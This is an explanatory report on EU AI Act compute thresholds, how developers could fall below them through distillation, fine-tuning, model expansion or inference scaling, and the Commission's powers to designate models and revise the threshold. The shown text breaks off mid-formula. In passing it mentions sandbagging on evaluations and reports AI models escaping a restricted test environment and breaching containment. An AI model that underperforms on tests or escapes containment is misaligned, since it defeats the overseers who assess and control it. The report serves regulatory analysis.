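# Regulators' powers to designate AI models and revise compute thresholds as defences against rule gaming

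## How fixed compute thresholds can be gamed, and two ways to respond

Several jurisdictions place extra legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Legislators have mostly defined which models these laws cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply or the regulator presumes that they apply. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while American measures have mostly used 10^26.

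Threshold gaming means arranging a product, or how it is accounted for, so that it falls outside a numerical rule while keeping what lawmakers wanted the rule to catch. Regulators can have two powers to counter this. Designation is a public authority's decision that a named model, product or firm falls under the rule's duties, whether or not it meets the threshold. Threshold revision changes the number for everyone.

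### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. It is a total and not a speed. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters (adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments that make up its training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are needed for the model to process the token, and about four more for the training algorithm to work out how to adjust the parameter. N includes only active parameters because some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so the full count would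 overstate the computation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the training compute of dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so their total and active parameter counts are the same. The formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. In one example from the guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and two trillion more tokens would put it over.

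A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, about 53,000 chips would reach 10^25 in a week. The European Commission accepts any method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

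### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about risk, which training compute measures only indirectly. Scaling laws describe an observed pattern in which models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler grant that none of these correlations is perfect and call training compute a very crude proxy, but they defend it as a first filter that regulators can use to identify models that deserve a closer look.

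Their case is largely practical. A developer has to reserve chips and money for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, therefore propose that the duty to notify should arise when the developer commits resources to the main training run. Outsiders can also check the figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and those records do not expose the model's design. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million in 2024 and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, which leaves most universities and small firms outside the rule.

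Regulators could measure capabilities directly instead of using compute, but evaluators can do this only once a model exists, and experts disagree about which tests to use. A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

Heim and Koessler also list as an advantage that compute is hard to circumvent, because less compute means a weaker model for a given architecture and training algorithm. This is true, but developers can change either the architecture or the algorithm.

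### Four gaps

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four techniques that reduce training compute while preserving capability, and ask how the law treats each. Developers could use these techniques to escape a rule, but the paper does not document a case of one doing so.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on specialised data. If the law counts each stage of training separately, a developer might be able to improve a model that is below the threshold without crossing it, even where training a better model from scratch would cross it. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning, so a developer gains little by splitting up the training. The cumulative count is harder to apply when a second firm does the fine-tuning. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of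 2 August deadline*, a law firm's note, reports that under the Commission's indicative test, the second firm becomes a provider with its own duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold for additional training compute at 15 percent of the original amount. By a published scaling law, 14.4 percent more training compute cuts a model's error by about 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise. Ordinary fine-tuning takes less than 1 percent, so a 15 percent rule would exempt it but catch retraining disguised as fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly and nobody could keep re-measuring it. Their rule is easier to administer, but it leaves out later improvements, which they accept can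 be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

**Reuse of existing models.** The best-known form of reuse is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about ten times, but the results they cite vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, a student model needed one-fiftieth of the usual compute. Pistillo and Villalobos note that most of the experiments were not designed to measure such savings, so the tenfold figure is better read as an order of magnitude.

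Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a version in which a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it in-house, and sells a student that falls below. They add that whether this works depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether anyone checks for unreleased models. When they wrote, the AI Act was unclear on how to count model reuse. The European Commission has since settled part of the question by saying, contrary to what they wanted, that the compute used to train the teacher need not count toward the student's total. The compute used to generate private synthetic training data does count, even for samples the developer discards, but producing a teacher's answers takes far less compute than training the teacher. Of the four gaps, this looks like the one that most easily lets a developer sell a highly capable model while accurately reporting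 a small amount of compute.

In **model expansion**, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and trains the enlarged version, which learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos found reported compute savings of between 20 and 76 percent. The Commission's guidelines include the original model's compute in the total, so splitting the training in two does not lower the count, but the savings from expansion still do. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch takes 8 × 10^24, even with every operation counted.

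A trained model also uses compute to answer each request, a process called inference. Letting it reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best, improves results without further training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute per request two to three orders of magnitude above usual can replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute.

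They doubted that many developers would do this just to escape a rule, since it makes every answer more expensive. But developers have good commercial reasons to do it anyway. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, puts inference first among the ways capability now moves from training to deployment, and finds that none of the EU, US and UK measures he surveyed addressed it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. That would be difficult in practice, because the same model can use little compute for one customer and a great deal for another, and the developer cannot know the figure before release.

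### Gaming and honest progress

These techniques all have purposes other than avoiding the law. Firms distil models because small models are cheap to run, and they reuse old models because starting again is wasteful. A regulator who had to prove intent to evade would usually lose, and intent hardly matters to the law's purpose.

The same goes for general improvements in method. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute buys, rises every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 6 × 10^23 in three years, and models that lawmakers meant to catch will drop below the threshold without any developer trying to evade it. The legal effect is the same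 as if developers had circumvented the rule, although Heim and Koessler insist, rightly as a matter of ethics, that this is natural progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), which looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, makes it a condition of any training threshold that models below it remain non-dangerous. Efficiency gains make that condition steadily harder to meet.

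The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because better counting rules can deal with training split into instalments and with creative accounting, but not with a model that really did take less compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos try to extend the counting rules to these cases too. Alongside the 15 percent test, they would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 for distilled and other reused models, and to somewhere between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 for expanded ones. They would also convert heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training. Each of these proposals is defensible on its own, but together they give developers several new thresholds to stay under, all of which depend on estimates of savings that will soon be out of date.

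### Rules, standards and the two powers

This problem fits an old legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because the legislator settles its content before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it required. Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules typically cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to follow and apply, because each person must guess what the authority will decide and the authority must then examine each case. When people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it.

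Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The fixes above make a threshold more complex, but even a threshold with four correction factors is still a rule, so it can miss cases its drafters did not foresee.

A revised threshold is still a fixed rule, so developers can still work out whether a model will be covered before they spend any money on it. Lowering the threshold catches efficient models that the old one missed, but also harmless models of the same size. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24, so a tenfold cut could have roughly doubled the number of firms under supervision. It is also unclear whether the threshold should be lowered or raised, since cheaper training brings small firms over a fixed threshold too.

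Designation works more like a standard. The authority assesses whether a particular model is as capable, or as influential, as the models the threshold was meant to catch, so a distilled model isn't exempt just because its compute figure is modest. Developers lose some certainty, because they may learn only after building a model that the duties apply to it. A fixed threshold can misclassify models, but it applies the same test to every developer, whereas an official can misread the evidence, treat one firm more leniently than another, or give way to lobbying. A developer that can no longer avoid the duties by trimming compute may still be able to avoid them by making its model deliberately underperform on tests.

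How much those costs matter depends partly on how many products are regulated. A regulator has to write a good rule only once, but case-by-case judgement takes new work each time and would be unworkable for thousands of products. It is at least possible for a few dozen models, which is one reason to take designation seriously for AI. The two powers also compensate for each other's limits to some extent, since designation can reach the occasional model that falls below the threshold and revision can deal with a whole generation that does.

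The value of either power depends on who decides, on what evidence, how fast, and who can stop the decision. The decision may lie with a specialist agency, a minister or a legislature, each open to different pressures. The evidence may be a developer's own compute figure, test results or a count of users, and whoever controls it has considerable influence over the outcome. Given the nine-month doubling, a revision that takes nine months to adopt rests on a calculation that is already off by roughly a factor of two. The power to stop a decision may belong to a court, to elected politicians or to the firm itself, if it can show that its model does not belong in the category. That power can protect a firm from a careless regulator, but it can also keep a dangerous model outside the rules while the dispute lasts.

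## The EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider, usually the firm that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must document any such model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, a category meant for models whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Their providers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces both tiers through its AI Office and can move a model into the upper tier by decision.

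### Three routes into the upper tier

Under the Act's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above the compute threshold of 10^25 operations has such capabilities, but this presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the firm proves otherwise. In practice, a model can enter the category through the presumption, a direct finding of high-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision.

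The EU relies mainly on the compute-based presumption to classify models. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it, which can be before training starts.

A direct finding of high-impact capabilities has almost no effect at present, though it looks stronger on paper because it doesn't depend on compute. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission takes the view that the upper-tier duties apply as soon as a model has such capabilities, without any decision. A developer whose model matched the best on the market at 5 × 10^24 operations would owe the full set of duties straight away. But the Act leaves it to the Commission to specify the tests through delegated acts, which are changes to a law's details that Parliament or the Council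 can block. Without such an act, the Commission accepts only two triggers for notification, which are crossing 10^25 operations and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that stays under the threshold has nothing to notify, even if its own results show that its model equals its rivals' best.

Designation is the remaining practical way to cover a capable model below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes designation as a complement to the threshold, for models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those captured by the set threshold".

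That wording differs from Article 51's. A model trained with 10^25 operations was near the frontier in 2023 but is well behind it now, so equivalence to such a model is a fairly low bar. Equivalence to the most advanced models is a much higher bar, and it rises every few months. The Commission's guidelines adopt this moving standard and expressly reject a fixed level of capability. Because recitals are not binding, a provider resisting designation would probably succeed in arguing for the higher standard, and the power is narrower than Recital 111 suggests.

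Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. The upper-tier duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can fine the provider for not notifying it. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the duties start only when it informs the provider. This difference is reasonable because a firm cannot follow duties it had no way of knowing about. But it also means that a developer who cuts its compute to stay below the threshold has no upper-tier duties for the period before the Commission acts.

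### DeepSeek-V3 and the criteria in Annex XIII

The best-known example of a highly capable model below the threshold is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

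This is about a third of the threshold. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, training on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reported results comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the best available. DeepSeek had good commercial reason to build the model this way, because a sparse model is cheaper to train and run.

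Outsiders can do this calculation only because DeepSeek published the figures. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms had released reasoning models, but that only DeepSeek had given detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. Other models may well have had a similar profile, but outsiders could not show it.

To designate such a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The Annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum score, so the Commission makes an overall judgement.

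The first criteria concern what went into the model, including its **number of parameters**. The Annex does not specify whether this means all parameters or only the active ones. The natural reading is all of them, which gives V3 671 billion and makes it a very large model despite its modest compute. Anyone who downloads V3's weights (the file of parameter values) can check that number, but for a closed model the Commission would need the developer's records.

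Another criterion is the **quality or size of the training data**. Size is easy to state in tokens, but quality may be more useful against threshold gaming because it lets the Commission take distillation into account. A student model has unusually good data, and the Commission can consider this even though it does not count the teacher's training compute. The evidence would be records of where the data came from.

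**Training compute** is also one of the criteria, so regulators weigh it alongside other factors even when a model is below the threshold. V3's compute, at a third of the threshold, would count somewhat against designating it but would not settle the matter. The Annex also accepts estimates of cost, training time or energy use in place of an operation count, so regulators can use electricity bills and chip rental invoices as evidence when a developer has disclosed nothing.

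The Commission must also consider **what kinds of input and output** the model handles, and the state of the art for each kind. V3 works with text, so it should be compared with other models on text, and its inability to produce images should not count against designation. The Annex specifically mentions biological sequences, presumably because a model that handles them could help design pathogens. But designation applies only to general-purpose models, so a system that only designed proteins would fall outside this part of the Act however dangerous it was. The guidelines likewise exclude models that only play chess or forecast the weather.

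The most direct evidence comes under **benchmarks and evaluations**, which include how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it has. Because tools and autonomy count, evaluators can test a model the way customers use it, with a search engine, a code editor and plenty of time to reason. Such tests capture much of the capability that developers now add after training. For V3, the obvious test would have been to run it and several upper-tier models on the same tasks with the same tools and budget. DeepSeek would have found it hard to argue to the Commission that V3 was unexceptional, because its own launch results presented the model as equal to the best.

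The last two criteria concern reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the Annex sets no figure for this. If a provider offers the model through its own website, its account records would show both numbers. The criteria work badly for a model that people can download, because nobody registers to run a copy. It is also unclear whether the customers of a cloud company that hosts the model count as its users. A provider that wanted to stay below 10,000 could rely on downloads and resellers and keep few accounts of its own. This would help it less than staying under the 10^25 compute threshold, because the 10,000 figure creates a presumption about only one of the seven criteria.

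It is debatable whether a model's reach alone can justify designation. Article 51 and Recital 111 treat impact as an alternative to capability. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission relies on that definition when it explains how a provider can leave the category. The provider of a popular but mediocre model would use the same definition to contest designation. The Commission could answer that the legislators would probably not have listed user counts in the Annex if they could never be enough. A careful Commission would use reach only to support a finding about capability.

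In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published six external studies relevant to these questions. One proposes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities, and another examines reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The studies do not bind the Commission, and their editors present them as the opinions of outside experts in an area that still lacks a clear scientific consensus. The Commission can change the criteria by delegated act, and could add such a method to the Annex if it settled on one.

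### From suspicion to court

If the Commission had held its present powers when V3 came out, it could easily have noticed the model, given the publicity and DeepSeek's technical report.

The AI Office would probably start by requesting information under Article 91, which lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. The Act would apply to DeepSeek, even though it is based in China, because it covers anyone who places a model on the EU market. The Commission could ask for compute records, the origin of the training data, test results and the number of European users. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request on the panel's behalf.

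The AI Office has limited power to test a model below the threshold. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to assess the provider's compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model with systemic risk. The second ground applies only if the model already has the status that the Commission is trying to establish. The AI Office would therefore have to rely on the compliance ground, for example by checking whether the compute estimate was honest, which gives it a weaker basis for testing how dangerous the model is.

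For V3 the gap would hardly matter, since the AI Office could download the weights and test them on its own computers. It could also test a closed model by buying access like any other customer. Formal powers matter more where the public version hides something, such as abilities that safeguards suppress. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand source code, weights and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to study the tests and prepare the model for them.

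Under Article 90, the panel can issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact and set out the facts and reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60.

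Article 52 provides for designation after an alert about concrete risk. Oddly, it does not mention an alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, although that would be the natural complaint about a frontier-level model below the threshold. In practice, the Commission can respond to such an alert by designating the model on its own initiative. Either kind of alert also allows the Commission to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which arguably fills the gap in the power to test. The Commission must inform the AI Board, where member states sit, before using those powers, but it does not have to act on an alert.

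The Commission would have to hear DeepSeek before deciding. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone facing an adverse individual decision the right to comment, to see the file and to receive reasons. Neither Article 52 nor the July 2026 regulation, which covers evaluations and fines, sets a deadline for the decision.

The upper-tier duties would begin on the day the Commission informed DeepSeek. A provider that releases a model under a qualifying open-source licence would also lose its exemption from some lower-tier transparency duties, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Designation would have limited effect on a model like V3, since DeepSeek could test it and report incidents but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The duties would have more effect on later versions and on the hosted service.

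DeepSeek could ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that if the Commission kept the designation. Each request needs objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reopen the case. The most obvious new reason would be that the best models had improved so much that V3 no longer matched them. Its designation would then rest mainly on reach. A designation made a year after release might be out of date within months.

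A firm cannot use a request for reassessment to reargue the original case, so if it thinks the Commission was wrong from the start, it has to go to court. It normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and it can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The duties continue in the meantime unless a judge suspends them. EU judges, who have already reviewed the Commission's designations of large online platforms, tend to leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but they check that the facts are accurate and support the conclusion. The Commission would therefore need a well-documented comparison of V3 with named models.

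### Rebuttal as the mirror image

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This provides a way to correct the threshold when it includes a model it shouldn't, while designation is for models it wrongly leaves out.

| | Provider rebuts the presumption | Commission designates under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Usual case | Model above 10^25 that is less capable than its compute suggests | Model below 10^25 that is more capable or influential than its compute suggests |
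| Who must make the case | The provider | The Commission |
| Duties while the question is open | Apply | Do not apply |
| When a successful case takes effect | When the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments | When the Commission informs the provider of the designation |
| What happens if the facts change | The provider must notify again | The provider may request reassessment, at the earliest after six months |

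Much the same evidence is relevant to designating a model below the threshold as to rebutting the presumption of systemic risk for a model above it. For a rebuttal, the European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details of the architecture, data, training techniques and tools. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a rebuttal should be easier at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 10^26. By the same logic, designation should be easier at 9 × 10^24 than at 9 × 10^23, though the Act doesn't rule out designation at the lower figure.

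Providers cannot get out of the category by pointing to their safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing. The Commission would probably give the same answer to a provider facing designation. Even after accepting a provider's rebuttal, the Commission can later designate the same model under Annex XIII, and it can reverse its acceptance if the provider's information turns out to have been wrong.

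Because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, the threshold mostly determines who has to prove the case and whether the duties apply in the meantime. A developer whose model used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP must assemble evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and must comply while the Commission reviews it. At 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer does not have to comply unless the Commission builds a case and designates the model. The lighter burden and the delay may be enough reason to stay just below the threshold if the model will be obsolete in a year.

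### Models that nobody notifies

The AI Office depends on providers to tell it about their models. It may not hear about a model either because the provider crossed the threshold and concealed it, or because the model is actually below the threshold but belongs in the category anyway.

Concealment is illegal, and training leaves physical traces that regulators can look for. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the hardware-based estimate of training compute with the one based on the model's design, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. V3's figures illustrate how the comparison might work. If A100 chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, 3.3 × 10^24 operations would take about 43,000 chip-weeks, or 5,000 chips for nearly nine weeks. A developer who declared that amount but had used three times as much would have to account for 15,000 chips over the same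 period, or for renting 5,000 chips for about six months. Cloud invoices would quickly reveal the difference. But a company that owns its data centres, perhaps on another continent, keeps its own records, so the comparison would depend on how much access the AI Office can get.

The Commission has also opened two channels for reporting providers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. This seems the most likely way for the Commission to learn of an undeclared training run. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), firms that build products on other companies' models can complain that a provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, which contain the substantive duties of both tiers.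 A customer could therefore report an upper-tier model whose provider skips the required risk assessment. If the model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, its provider has no upper-tier duties, so a customer could not report the missing assessment as a breach.

A developer whose model is below the threshold does not have to send the Commission a compute figure. It should keep monitoring its total in case it crosses the threshold later, but the Commission gets no notification about a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is in the range where gaming would happen. The AI Office has to spot capable models through published test results, developers' marketing and its experts' own work. That should be enough for a famous model, since companies rarely keep quiet about matching the leaders. A model that reaches the market mainly inside other firms' products would be easier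 to miss.

Models that companies keep in-house are even harder to designate. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites the *New York Times*'s finding that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before release. The same exemption helps a developer who distils a model from a teacher model kept in-house.

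### Proving that a model is equivalent

Once the AI Office has noticed a model, it has to show that the model matches "the most advanced models", but the Act does not specify how many models that phrase covers. The number matters because almost nothing trained below 10^25 would match the single best model in the world, while a good deal might match the twentieth best. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a similar ranking would give the Commission a workable way to decide which models are "equivalent". The Commission would have to defend the cut-off, but the provider would have a definite standard to contest.

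A model may also match the leading models at writing software but trail them badly in biology, and neither Article 51 nor the Annex settles whether it has to match them in every field. An average score could hide the one ability that matters for safety. Since the category is meant to control risk, it would make sense to treat parity in a single dangerous field as sufficient. But a provider could object that "general-purpose" implies breadth, and no court has decided the question.

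Evaluation scores depend on how the evaluators phrase the task, which tools they allow and how long they let the model reason, so two competent teams can get different results from the same model. There is a real risk that a developer will sandbag, deliberately making its model score low to avoid designation, but it also wants high scores to attract customers. That commercial pressure probably protects the Commission better than any rule of evidence, except when a developer sells privately to a few clients.

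An unjustified designation also does harm, because it imposes testing and reporting duties on a firm that may be far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Competitors would have an interest in encouraging one. The Commission's duty to give reasons and the prospect of a lawsuit restrain it from designating carelessly or for political ends. They also slow it down, and the standard changes so fast that a slow decision may be useless.

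### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requiring corrective measures and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

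The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their upper-tier duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of which providers belong in the upper tier. Sending requests to so many firms is also a sensible way to find candidates for designation, provided that staff have time to compare the answers.

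The scientific panel is newer still. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026, for renewable 24-month terms according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. Most of them work in universities. Their tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising it on how to classify models, and the expertise the Commission recruited includes measuring compute. A special meeting on 9 October covered incidents in which companies had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor models, and AI systems that help to improve themselves. The panel then contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. Its work so far has mostly concerned such firms, which are the least likely to need designating. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects,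 according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Staffing may limit the power more than the law does. The *New York Times* put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people in September 2026, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify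 claims about compute use and test results. A designation takes more work than either check, because the AI Office has to produce the evidence itself and then defend it.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026. Its report on the panel's November meeting mentions neither an alert nor a designation. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No list seems to be public yet, and the Commission's page for Article 52 does not link to one. A public list would help enforcement as well as transparency, because competitors, customers and researchers could see which capable models were missing and tell the AI Office.

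## The EU's power to change the compute threshold

The Commission can also change the compute threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to do so "when necessary", but the threshold is still the 10^25 operations that legislators agreed on in December 2023. Critics widely regard that figure as out of date, though some of the reasons for changing it support a higher threshold and others a lower one.

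### Who can change the number, and who can stop it

Article 51(3) obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act as technology develops, so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission acknowledges this duty in its *General FAQ*. But the Act sets no deadline and no test of when a change is necessary. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but the law in that case set a deadline. A government that sued over the compute threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary, which is hard when experts disagree about whether the threshold should go up or down.

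The article mentions two developments that might justify changing the threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because it brings more firms over the threshold. The European Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators, so one delegated act could both change the threshold and introduce capability tests. The Commission has suggested that it might add further thresholds as well as moving the existing one.

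The Commission drafts the act, and Article 97 of the AI Act requires it to consult experts from every member state before adopting it. The Commission then sends the adopted act to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, but neither can amend it. Either can also extend that period by another three months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner.

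Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block an act, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, so France and Germany, which have wanted a higher threshold, could not stop the Commission from lowering it unless many other governments joined them.

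The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, with effect from the day after the decision is published. Revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force. If Parliament disliked a new threshold but had missed its chance to object, revoking the power would therefore leave that threshold in place, and only new legislation could then change it.

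The Treaty also reserves the "essential elements" of an area for legislation. Chamon (2018), in *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU*, explains that judges can apply this limit by asking both whether the legislators delegated too much and whether the Commission went beyond what they delegated. It would be difficult to argue that the legislators delegated too much here, because a number that approximates a legal category looks like the sort of technical detail Article 290 was written for.

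Whether the Commission had exceeded its power would depend on the new threshold. In a 2012 case about the surveillance of sea borders, the Court of Justice treated rules as essential if adopting them required political choices between conflicting interests. Creating the systemic-risk category, defining it and attaching duties to it were choices of that kind, and raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would not change them. Lowering it to 10^23 might, because the Commission already uses that figure as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, so the Act's two tiers would almost merge. At the other extreme, if the threshold were higher than the compute used to train any existing model, the presumption would apply to none of them.

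Developers could challenge a threshold change in court more easily than civil society groups could. If a lower threshold brought a developer into the upper tier, the developer could probably challenge the act directly. A civil society group that objected to a higher threshold would struggle to do so, because EU courts rarely let such groups sue over general rules. It would have to persuade a government or Parliament to bring the case.

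### Two formulas that point in opposite directions

Suppose that the Commission wants the threshold to keep covering only models near the frontier. The compute behind those models grows by some factor g each year, so the threshold has to grow at the same rate:

T = T0 × g^t

Here T0 is the original threshold and t is the number of years since legislators set it. Erben and colleagues put the growth in frontier compute at four- to five-fold a year. Taking the middle of that range, after three years:

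10^25 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

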